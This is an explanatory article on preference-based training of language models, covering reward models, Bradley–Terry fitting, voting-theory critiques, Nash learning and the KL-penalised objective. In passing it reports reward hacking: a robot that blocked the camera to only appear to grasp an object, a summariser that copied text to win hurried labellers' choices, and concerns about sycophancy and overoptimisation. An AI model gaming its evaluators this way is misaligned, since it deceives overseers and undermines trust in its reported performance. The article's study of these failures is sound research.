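# Single-turn preference learning for language models and its limits

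## What is preference-based training of language models?

Preference-based training improves a language model by having people choose between its outputs. A person reads two or more answers to the same request and picks the best. Developers use thousands of these picks to fit a numerical measure of quality, then adjust the model so that its answers score higher. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. The standard version scores one answer at a time, which is enough for a summary because one answer finishes the job. But a conversation, or a task that needs software tools, goes on for many exchanges, and an answer in the middle may matter mostly for what it leads to.

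### Predicting text and answering people

Developers first train a language model to predict text. In this stage, called pretraining, they feed a neural network an enormous collection of documents, mostly from the web, and adjust the network until it gives good probabilities for the next token (a word or a piece of one). Software can then use the network to generate text. The network assigns a probability to every possible next token, the software draws one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats.

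A pretrained model produces a plausible continuation of a document, which may or may not be an answer. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows this with Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model gives the right name, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order, a gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which had further training of the kind this section describes, gives the name and the dates of Bush's two terms, then stops. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had the same problem as the Llama model. A user who asked it to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old might well get more requests like it instead of an explanation (Fortune, 2022). Such requests are a plausible continuation because, on a web page, the user's request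 could easily be one item in a list.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) pointed out that the training objective, predicting the next token of a web page, differs from the goal of following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Developers can narrow the gap by continuing the same training on good answers that people have written, but *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gave several reasons why imitation falls short. The objective doesn't distinguish serious errors, such as inventing a fact, from trivial ones, such as picking a different synonym. It also pushes the model to imitate weak examples along with strong ones. And when the model writes on its own, its text can drift away from anything in the examples and get worse as a result.

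### Why comparisons

The alternative is to specify what makes an output good and train towards that, which is hard even for simple tasks where people can easily recognise a good result. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes training a simulated hopping robot to do a backflip. Researchers spent two hours writing a scoring rule, a formula that multiplied the robot's backward rotation by a weighted mix of its height and other measurements, and the robot learned a clumsy flip. When a person instead spent less than an hour picking the better of two video clips, about 900 times, the robot learned a more elegant one.

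Summarisation researchers had long relied on ROUGE, a score that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with one written by a person. Stiennon and colleagues found that, for pairs of summaries from models trained by imitation, the one with the higher ROUGE score was the one their human labellers preferred about 57% of the time. For pairs from their own better model, the rate was about 50%, which is chance level.

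People can also rate each output, and Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues initially tried ratings from 1 to 10 in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). A rating in principle carries more information than a choice, but two careful labellers used the scale differently, many scores clustered around values such as 7 and 8, and labellers shifted their standards as the model changed. Asking labellers to choose the best of several outputs avoids most of these problems because they don't have to use a scale, but they still disagree. When two of the researchers each picked the best of four texts, they agreed only about 60% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

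### The basic terms

Suppose a user asks a model to book dinner for four on Friday. The model asks which part of town, and the user says near the station. The model queries a booking service, which returns three restaurants with free tables. The model proposes one, the user agrees, and the model books a table.

A *reply* is everything the model writes before the user or a tool next responds. The question about the part of town and the query to the booking service are both replies. A *turn* is one reply and the response that follows it. The *trajectory* is the full sequence of replies and responses, from the request for dinner to the confirmed table.

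The *policy* is the model itself, viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible output. After the opening request, it might give a 60% chance to asking about location and 10% to naming a restaurant immediately. Training changes these probabilities. The *reward* is a number that rates how good something is. Developers can assign it to a single reply, based on whether the question was sensible, or to the trajectory, based on whether four people got a table that suited them. The two ratings can conflict. A user who compares first replies side by side may prefer a confident restaurant tip to a question, even if the question leads to a better evening.

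Preference-based training began in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. The terms policy, reward and trajectory come from this field. In reinforcement learning, the policy chooses actions, such as moving a joystick or bending a robot's knee, and each action changes the situation in which the next one is chosen.

### Clips of games and robots

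People had trained programs on human ratings and rankings for years, but on small problems. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), a joint project of OpenAI and the AI laboratory DeepMind, scaled the idea up to neural networks that played Atari games and controlled simulated robots. Such networks need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, far more than anyone can watch, so the researchers trained a second network, the reward predictor, to score their behavior in place of a human judge.

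Three processes ran in parallel. The policy acted in the game or simulator and learned to maximise predicted reward. From time to time, the system showed a person two clips of the policy's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and the person picked the better one, called a tie or declined to compare them. The reward predictor trained on all the choices so far.

The predictor gave a reward to every single step, that is, to each pair of an observation $o_t$ and an action $a_t$. A clip's score was the plain sum over its steps:

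$$\hat{R}(\text{clip}) = \sum_t \hat{r}(o_t, a_t)$$

The researchers used the Bradley–Terry model to fit $\hat{r}$ so that the clips people tended to choose had higher sums. This turned a judgement on a whole clip into a reward for each moment within it. Clips worked much better than single frames, because people needed a while to understand what they were looking at and a longer clip gave the predictor more information per judgement. To save further human effort, the system trained several predictors and had people judge the pairs on which their predictions differed most, although in some tasks this worked less well than choosing pairs at random.

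Human feedback covered less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 comparisons brought the policy close to the performance of reinforcement learning with the true reward, though training was less stable. Human choices were between 50% and 100% as efficient as choices from a program that knew the true reward. On one task, a four-legged walker, human choices worked better than the program's because the labellers had instructions to prefer a robot that stood upright. With 1,400 of the program's choices, the policy performed slightly better than with the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggested that the learned reward had become higher for behaviour that usually comes before success, which gives the agent earlier feedback. The human results come from one run per task, and one of the researchers made the comparisons on two of the eight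 tasks.

The Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human comparisons, the policies learned a good deal on most of the seven games but fell short of ordinary reinforcement learning on several. In Qbert, the policy never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing to judge. In Enduro, a racing game, people rewarded any progress towards overtaking, and the policy beat the standard algorithm.

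Some failures foreshadowed later problems. When the researchers collected comparisons only at the start, a Pong policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to endless rallies. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) explained that the predictor could overestimate the reward in situations on which it had no feedback. OpenAI also reported that a robot that was supposed to grasp an object put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to the evaluators to be grasping it.

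In this design, people judged a second or two of behaviour, but the policy learned to maximise the predicted reward over a much longer stretch of play. The reinforcement learning algorithm connected early moves to later rewards.

### The move to text

Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to language models two years later. They started from a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and trained it on four tasks. Two tasks were to continue a book excerpt, one with positive, happy text and the other with vividly descriptive text. The other two were to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. Labellers saw four outputs at a time and picked the best.

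Training a model to write in a particular style took little data. After 5,000 comparisons, labellers preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's 88% of the time for happy text and 86% for descriptive text. The continuations were only 24 tokens long, and readers can tell at a glance whether text is happy or descriptive.

OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes a model trained to summarise text using 60,000 human comparisons. Labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time on Reddit and 84% on news. But the researchers called the model a "smart copier", because it copied 71% of its sentences word for word from the source on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles. A trivial program that copied the first three sentences beat it. Copying did keep the summaries truthful. The researchers counted 26 of 30 Reddit summaries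 and 29 of 30 news summaries as accurate, against 6 of 30 for the untrained model on each. Still, they thought the human summaries were better. The paper attributes this mismatch to hurried labellers, who could work fast by choosing whichever summary copied. The training worked as designed, so the model learned to produce the copied summaries they chose.

An accident in the same project showed how strongly the reward steers a model. A code change flipped the signs of both the reward and the penalty that kept the text natural. Labellers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low marks, so the model learned to write fluent text of that kind, whatever the prompt.

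Stiennon and colleagues, largely the same group, returned to Reddit summaries with larger models and much more careful labelling. Ziegler's team had collected labels continuously during training, so they noticed bad labelling too late. Stiennon's team sent out comparisons in large batches, trained the labellers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and checked their choices against the researchers' own. Labellers and researchers agreed 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another. The filtered dataset contained 123,169 posts, and the team collected 64,832 comparisons.

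The results were more convincing this time. Labellers preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to the posters' own summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger trained only to imitate human summaries. The feedback models also performed nearly as well on news articles, which they had not been trained on, as a model trained on news summaries. Part of their advantage came from writing longer summaries. Correcting for length reduced the preference for them over the human summaries by about five percentage points, though the larger feedback model, with 6.7 billion parameters, still won about 65% of the time. The labelling took thousands of hours, and the team could not put the same effort into collecting excellent human summaries to imitate, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from training on comparisons and how much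 from the care that went into the data.

### From a stretch of behaviour to a single reply

When preference-based training moved from robots to text, the episode, which is one complete run of a task in reinforcement learning, shrank to a single response. For Christiano and colleagues, an episode was a long series of actions, each of which altered what came next. For Ziegler and colleagues, it was one prompt and one continuation, and training used two million of them. Stiennon and colleagues gave one reward for the entire summary, and the episode ended there. Each token still formally counts as an action, but nobody responds between tokens. Lambert notes that RLHF also differs from ordinary reinforcement learning in that the next prompt comes from a dataset, regardless of what the model has just written. A problem with one choice per episode is called a contextual bandit.

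The change did no harm for these tasks, since a summary is complete once it is written. It was not an obvious mistake for the first general assistants either. Of the customer prompts on which Ouyang and colleagues collected comparisons, 45.6% asked for a piece of writing and only 8.4% were chat. In a conversation, developers can put everything said so far into the prompt and score the next reply, but the score doesn't take into account what the user says afterwards. In the restaurant example, the question about the part of town would be scored before the user had answered it.

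Comparisons can also be used to train on several turns of a conversation. The sum over the steps of a clip could instead be a sum over turns, if people were willing to read and compare them. Ziegler and colleagues had already named dialogue as an especially relevant use for the method, because it is difficult to define the goal of a dialogue without the human participant. But single replies were cheaper to collect and quicker to judge, and the procedure that spread through the industry was built on them.

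### The three stages

That procedure took its standard form with InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, trained by Ouyang and colleagues. First, people write demonstrations of good replies, and developers train the pretrained model to imitate them. InstructGPT used about 13,000 prompts for this step. Second, labellers rank several replies to the same prompt, and developers use the rankings to train a *reward model*, a network that takes a prompt and a reply and returns a single number. This step used 33,000 prompts. Third, in policy training, the model writes replies to a further set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely. This step used 31,000 prompts and no new human labels. Lambert writes that by 2026 RLHF had become one part of a longer sequence of training after pretraining, alongside newer methods in which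 a program checks whether an answer is correct.

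## How do pairwise choices become a reward?

A choice between two replies shows which one a person liked better, but policy training requires a score for each reply. Developers convert these choices into scores with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. Chess ratings work in much the same way. A player's rating comes from wins and losses, and the difference between two ratings predicts who will win.

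### The Bradley–Terry model

Suppose every reply has a positive strength $s$, and a person picks reply A over reply B with a probability equal to A's share of their combined strength:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{s_A}{s_A + s_B}$$

A reply of strength 3 beats a reply of strength 1 three times out of four. A neural network can output any number, including negative ones, so it is convenient to write each strength as $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the reward. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r_A}$ then gives

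$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B)$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. If the rewards are equal, each reply has a 50% chance of being chosen. A gap of 1 gives the reply with the higher reward a 73% chance, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

The formula uses only the difference between the two rewards, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. Because labellers compare replies to the same prompt, one could also add a different constant for each prompt and fit the choices equally well. A reward of 4 for a poem and 2 for a recipe is therefore no evidence that the poem is better. Ouyang and colleagues had to set the zero point themselves, and shifted InstructGPT's rewards so that the replies their labellers had written averaged 0. The choices do constrain the scale, however. If all rewards doubled,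 a predicted 73% chance that a labeller chooses a given reply would become 88%, and the predictions would no longer match the choices.

To fit the rewards, developers look for the network parameters $\theta$ that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. That means multiplying together the probabilities of all the choices. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and flipping the sign turns it into a loss to minimise:

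$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_w) - r_\theta(x, y_l)\big)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the reply the labeller chose and $y_l$ the one the labeller rejected. If the network already scores the chosen reply 1 higher, the loss on that pair is 0.31. If it scores the chosen reply 1 lower, the loss is 1.31. Training pushes the gap between the scores wider in proportion to the probability the network gave to the rejected reply being chosen, which is 27% in the first case and 73% in the second. It therefore changes the network most where a choice contradicts its scores. When many people judge the same pair and 60% pick A, the average loss is lowest when A scores about 0.41 higher, because $\sigma$ of that gap is 0.6.

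### InstructGPT's reward model

The network that computes $r_\theta$ is usually a language model with a different final layer. Ouyang and colleagues took a model already trained on demonstrations, removed the final layer, which scores possible next tokens, and trained the network to output a reward. They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model even for their 175-billion-parameter policy, because it saved computing power and training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable.

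Their labellers ranked between four and nine replies to each prompt. Ranking is quicker than judging pairs one by one, since four ranked replies give 6 pairs and nine give 36. But in a ranking of nine, each reply belongs to eight pairs. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, a single pass through the data could train the reward model on the same reply up to eight separate times. The model overfitted, matching the training examples too closely and doing worse on new ones. The researchers instead kept all the pairs from a prompt in one batch element and averaged their losses. This prevented the overfitting, and the network had to process each reply only once.

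About 40 contractors, screened for sensitivity to different groups' preferences and skill at spotting harmful text, labelled the data. They agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and a second group hired without the screening test agreed 77.3% of the time. To test whether the reward model had learned the tastes of particular people, the researchers divided the labellers into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. The reward models predicted the choices of labellers in the training groups 72.4% of the time and those of the held-out group 69.6% of the time. The drop is small, but all five groups came from the same pool of contractors, so it is weak evidence that the models would predict the general public's choices nearly as accurately.

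An accuracy of 72.4% may have been close to the best possible, because labellers agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time. The maximum lies between 72.6% and about 84%, depending on how the disagreement was spread across pairs. If labellers were unanimous on some pairs and chose at random on the rest, no predictor could score above 72.6%. If they were equally likely to disagree on every pair, a perfect predictor could reach about 84%.

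### Collecting choices, and choices in conversations

Many labelling interfaces let labellers record how much better one reply is than the other. Lambert describes five-point scales, from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", and an eight-point scale without ties that Bai and colleagues used at Anthropic in 2022. Developers then usually reduce the answer to a plain choice before training, so the Bradley–Terry loss treats a far better reply exactly like a slightly better one. The choice also only compares the replies shown, so the label marks one as the winner even though both may be wrong.

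Human choices are expensive to collect. Lambert estimates that a small contract with a data company costs around $500,000, with the data typically delivered in weekly batches over six weeks. Because different models write differently, Lambert advises collecting comparisons on replies from the model being trained or a close relative. Many newer projects skip human labelling and use judgements from other AI models.

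The method needs little change to handle conversations. In the interface that Bai and colleagues built, a labeller chats with the model, sees two candidate replies and picks one. The conversation traditionally continues from the chosen reply. For training, the conversation history serves as the prompt $x$, and the two candidates become $y_w$ and $y_l$. If the labeller chose at every turn, a five-turn conversation yields five examples. The labeller never responds to the rejected candidate, so the data don't show how the conversation would have continued from it. The same labeller usually writes the prompts and judges the replies, since someone has to keep the conversation going. Lambert raises the concern that this encourages sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

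### How accurate are reward models now?

Researchers test a reward model on pairs or groups of replies where they know which one is better, and count how often the model scores that reply highest. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) used 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished requests from real users. Most prompts have one good reply and three bad ones, so random guessing would pick the good one 25% of the time. Leading reward models scored at least 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench, which used pairs.

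The best reward model at publication, Skywork-Reward-V2 with 8 billion parameters, averaged 84.1%. It scored 98.4% at telling relevant answers from off-topic ones and 96.7% on safety, but 77.6% on mathematics and 66.3% on precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u". Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model prompted to act as a judge, scored higher on mathematics (89.8%) but lower overall. One part of the test covers questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. On these questions, a good reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one without strongly favouring red over green.

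A reward model's benchmark score predicts how well it picks the best of several answers, but is a less reliable guide to how well it trains a policy. Malik and colleagues had a model write 16 answers to each question and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score and the quality of the kept answers had a correlation of 0.87. The link was much weaker for policy training. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies, and some of the top scorers produced poor ones because they came from a different family of base models than the policy.

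Judging a whole task is different from judging a single reply. *OSReward*, a benchmark from July 2026, tests how accurately AI judges can tell whether an agent operating a computer has succeeded. According to the paper, training commonly requires about 90% accuracy. Claude Opus 4.8 came closest at 89.7%, and the judges' accuracies spanned twenty percentage points.

Judges are less accurate when the better reply depends on who is asking. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,830 pairs in which one reply met a particular user's stated needs and the other deliberately did not. Human checkers rated both kinds of reply highly for factual accuracy and helpfulness, but on the user's own criteria the first kind averaged above 4.8 out of 5 and the second below 1.5. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 75.94% accuracy in its best subject area. The judges did not see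 the user's profile, so they could rely only on preferences the user shared with everyone else. The rejected replies were also rated slightly less helpful, which probably made the judges' task somewhat easier.

### When raters want different things

The Bradley–Terry model treats disagreement as noise around a single shared scale. Suppose instead that 60% of raters value reply A at 1 and reply B at 0, while the other 40% value A at 0 and B at 5. The average value is 0.6 for A and 2 for B. But if each rater always picks the reply they value more, A wins 60% of the comparisons, and its fitted reward is 0.41 higher than B's. The labels would be the same even if the minority valued B at 500.

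In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects the labels but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity or the instructions the rater received. They imagine a chatbot that advises school students on university admissions and learns from its mostly well-off customers. Most of these customers prefer replies that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. The majority have slightly less to read, but poorer students lose information they need in order to pay for university.

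They also proved what the fitted reward amounts to. With unlimited data, all pairs compared equally often, and a network able to represent any reward, Bradley–Terry training ranks replies by their *Borda count*, a voting rule:

$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|} \sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a, b)$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of replies and $p(a,b)$ is the share of raters who pick $a$ over $b$. A reply's Borda count is its average win rate against the set. Ranking replies by Borda count gives the same order as ranking them by average value if hidden context shifts the value of every reply in the same random way, as ordinary inattention might. The two rankings can differ when one reply matters a lot to a few people. A better algorithm can't always fix this, because two populations with different average values can produce the same choices.

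Real people are less consistent than this proof assumes. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) assume that each user's choices follow a Bradley–Terry model. People with a weak preference then often pick the reply they like less, so the totals partly reflect how strong preferences are. In the example above, the majority would pick A only 73% of the time and the minority less than 1% of the time. A would win 44% of comparisons overall, and the fitted reward would correctly favour B, which has the higher average value. But the logistic curve flattens out for large gaps in value. If the majority valued A at 2 instead of 1, A would win 53% of comparisons and the fitted reward would favour it, even though B would still have the higher average value (2 against 1.2).

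### Rewards as elections

Fitting a reward model to preference labels is like counting votes, and economists and political theorists have long studied the faults of voting rules. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five voters. Two rank the colours red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green. Counting pairwise wins gives red 7, blue 6 and green 2, so a reward fitted to these votes favours red, although three of the five voters like blue best. If green were removed, blue would win. Similarly, how a reward model ranks two replies can depend on which other replies the labellers compared them with.

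Borda voting also rewards lying. If the three blue voters falsely claimed to prefer green to red, the count would be blue 6, green 5 and red 4. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters who want to influence a model have the same incentive.

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, tested reward fitting against two standard requirements. *Pareto optimality* requires the result to rank one reply above another if every voter does. *Pairwise majority consistency* requires that if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the result must be that ranking. They proved that linear rewards, which are weighted sums of fixed features of a reply, can violate both requirements when fitted with the Bradley–Terry loss or any of a wide class of similar losses. The fitted reward can contradict a unanimous preference because a single set of weights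 has to serve all the comparisons, and getting one pair right may increase the loss on the others by more than it reduces the loss on that pair.

How far this applies to real reward models is debatable. Their last step is a weighted sum, but training also changes the features that go into it. If the reward is unrestricted, the Bradley–Terry fit respects unanimous verdicts, but the problem with majorities remains. Ge and colleagues designed a voting rule for linear rewards that meets both requirements. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), Hollender and Kraiczy showed that reweighting the Bradley–Terry loss can restore both properties, and Xiao and colleagues showed that majority consistency holds if a single rater labels each comparison. None of these results recovers information about how strongly people feel.

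### Distributions and personal rewards

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed keeping the disagreement visible. Their reward model outputs a range of values for each reply, for instance a mean $\mu$ and a spread $s$. The probability of a choice becomes

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, another S-shaped curve. A wide spread marks a reply whose value seems to depend on something the reward model can't see.

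They tried this on Anthropic's public preference data, in which half the comparisons were judged on helpfulness and half on harmlessness. They used jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, and counted how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. An ordinary reward model did so 52.4% of the time when trained on the helpfulness half, 3.7% when trained on the harmlessness half, and 25.1% when trained on both. But the model trained only on harmlessness judged helpfulness no better than chance. One of the new models preferred the harmful answer 32.1% of the time, which fell to 13.4% when each reply was scored by the bottom end of its range. Its accuracy on helpfulness stayed at 66.2%. They tested only the scores and did not train a chatbot on them.

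A more direct answer is to give different people different rewards. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that if 60% of people want direct answers and 40% want careful caveats, a model can give each group what it wants. Personalised models beat general ones by 15–30% on the LaMP benchmark, according to the paper. Gârbacea accepts that personalisation can trap users in filter bubbles or make them easier to manipulate, and proposes safety limits that would apply to everyone.

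Rewards tailored to individual users are hard to learn. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned five reward models for the task in their benchmark, four of them with methods designed for varied preferences. The five scored between 49% and 68%, below the best general judges. Adding a user's history to the input of a standard reward model made it less accurate. The benchmark has only one query per user, which puts methods that learn a person's tastes from many choices at a disadvantage, but new users of a real product have no history at all.

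### Cycles and Nash learning

Some patterns of choice don't fit any reward. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) describes a population with three types of people choosing among three replies. One type always picks reply 2 over reply 1, another picks 1 over 3, and the third picks 3 over 2. Each type is indifferent about the other pairs. If the types are equally common, 2 beats 1, 1 beats 3, and 3 beats 2, each two times out of three. Because these preferences form a cycle, no reward can score the winner of every pair above the loser. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three replies the same reward and predicts 50% for every pair.

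Tiny changes in the population then have large effects on the policy. If the first type makes up 32% of the population and the others 34% each, reply 1 gets a slightly higher reward than the rest, and a policy that only maximises reward will always give reply 1.

Munos and colleagues drop the single number. Their *preference model* reads two replies together and outputs the probability $\mathcal{P}(y \succ y')$ that a randomly chosen person prefers $y$ to $y'$. It can represent a cycle because nothing forces its answers to fit on one scale. Training then looks for the policy that does best against its toughest opponent:

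$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi \min_{\pi'} \mathcal{P}(\pi \succ \pi')$$

This is a two-player game whose solution is a *Nash equilibrium*, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In the example, the equilibrium policy chooses replies 1 and 2 with probability 34% each and reply 3 with probability 32%, so a small shift in the population changes the policy's behaviour only slightly.

The policy writes one reply to a prompt and an opponent writes another. The opponent is a blend of the current policy and the reference policy, which is the model before preference training. The preference model estimates the probability that the policy's reply would win, and that probability is the reward. The same game can be played over whole conversations, which is one way to do multi-turn training.

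The researchers tested the method on Reddit summaries, with the language model PaLM 2 Large as judge. Their best version won 59.8% of the time against a model trained with ordinary RLHF, but other settings of the blend did worse, and some lost to the RLHF model. They caution against concluding that their method is better, because the two approaches relied on different learned models and they had not tuned either carefully. Comparing replies in pairs also takes more computation than scoring each one. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) avoids retraining by sampling a set of replies and solving the game among them, but the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of replies. Sixteen replies form 120 pairs, whereas a reward model would need to produce only 16 scores.

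Nash learning follows majorities, so it chooses blue in the colour example. It does not help a minority with strong feelings. When 60% of people pick A over B, the equilibrium is to always give A, however much B matters to the other 40%.

Gölz and colleagues measure how bad this can get using *distortion*, the best average satisfaction that any policy could achieve divided by what a training method actually achieves, in the worst case. Distortion depends on $\beta$, which describes how reliably people pick the reply they value more. Nash learning has a distortion of about $\beta/2$, and no method can do better when each user supplies only one comparison. RLHF has a distortion of at least about $\beta$, and it can grow exponentially with $\beta$ when the policy must also stay close to the reference policy, as in normal training. We can infer little about typical cases from these worst-case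 figures. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) notes that the guarantee for Nash learning covers the average over the whole population but not subgroups, and that training a separate policy for every combination of $K$ overlapping groups could mean up to $2^K$ learning problems, each with a fraction of the data.

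## How is a model trained against that reward?

The standard method trains the policy to raise its score from the reward model, with a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, which is usually the model already trained on demonstrations. The policy that best balances score against penalty has an exact formula, but nobody can compute it for real text, so developers approximate it with reinforcement learning algorithms such as PPO and GRPO.

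### Reward minus a penalty

Training looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The expectation is the average reward when prompts $x$ come from a dataset $D$ and the policy writes the replies $y$. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference policy. For one prompt, it is

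$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

It is zero when the two policies give every reply the same probability, and positive otherwise. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how much extra reward is needed to offset a given difference between the policies.

Without the penalty, the best policy would give only the highest-scoring reply to each prompt. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse. It would happen even with a perfect reward model, because any probability left on the second-best reply lowers the average score. In practice, the text becomes less fluent and more repetitive. The penalty also keeps the policy's replies close to the kind of text on which the reward model was trained (*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models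 Part I*, 2023). Ouyang and colleagues included the penalty to limit overoptimisation, in which the score keeps rising while the replies get worse.

### The best possible policy

The objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derive line by line. For a single prompt, we want to maximise the average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence. Both are averages over the policy's replies, so we can combine them into one. Dividing by $-\beta$ then turns this into a minimisation:

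$$\min_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right] = \min_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

The denominator on the right looks like a probability for each reply, but these numbers don't add up to 1. Dividing them by their sum $Z(x)$ fixes that and gives a proper policy:

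$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The quantity to minimise is then $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. $Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. Its probability for each reply is the reference probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

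Suppose there are only two possible replies. The reference policy gives A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1, the rewards are 0 for A and 1 for B, and $\beta$ is 0.5. Multiplying A's probability by $e^0 = 1$ leaves it at 0.9, and multiplying B's by $e^2 \approx 7.39$ raises it to 0.739. Dividing both by their sum, 1.639, gives new probabilities of about 0.55 for A and 0.45 for B. The best policy still gives A more often, although B has the higher reward.

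We can check this against the alternatives. The new policy earns an average reward of 0.45 and has a KL divergence of 0.41, so its objective is about 0.25. The reference policy has an objective of 0.1. Always giving B would earn the full reward of 1, but its KL divergence would be $\log 10 \approx 2.30$ and its objective $-0.15$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy would give B more than 99.9% of the time, and with $\beta = 2$ it would do so only about 15% of the time.

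A reply that the reference policy never gives keeps a probability of zero, whatever its reward. Adding the same constant to all the rewards for a prompt leaves the optimal policy unchanged, because it multiplies $Z(x)$ and every reply's weight by the same factor. The arbitrary zero point of a Bradley–Terry reward therefore has no effect on it. The scale of the rewards matters, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$.

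This makes values of $\beta$ hard to compare across projects. Ouyang and colleagues used 0.02 for InstructGPT. In their tests, human ratings were best at around 0.01 to 0.02 and poor at 0 and 2. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) used 0.05 but lowered it to 0.0325 for 70-billion-parameter reward models, which worked better with a weaker penalty. Ziegler and colleagues sometimes adjusted $\beta$ during training to hold the KL divergence at a target, but most later projects fix $\beta$ in advance.

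Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayesian inference, the standard rule for updating beliefs on evidence. The reference policy is the prior belief about what to write, $e^{r/\beta}$ is the evidence, and $\pi^*$ is the updated belief. They conclude that reinforcement learning is a poor framework for fine-tuning language models. Maximising reward without the KL term degrades the text, while other methods that bring a model close to a target distribution work well without reinforcement learning. Their argument treats a whole text as one choice, with no changing situation to respond to, which fits a single reply better than a conversation.

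### Learning from samples

Computing $\pi^*$ directly would mean adding up $Z(x)$ over every possible reply. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ replies that are 100 tokens long. Training therefore works from samples. Let $R(y)$ be the reward of a reply after subtracting the penalty, and $\theta$ the parameters of the policy. The gradient, which is the direction in which to change $\theta$ to raise the average reward fastest, is

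$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

The identity $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$ turns the gradient of the expected reward from a sum over all replies into an average over the replies the policy generates. The software samples some replies and raises the log-probability of each in proportion to its reward. REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992, works this way.

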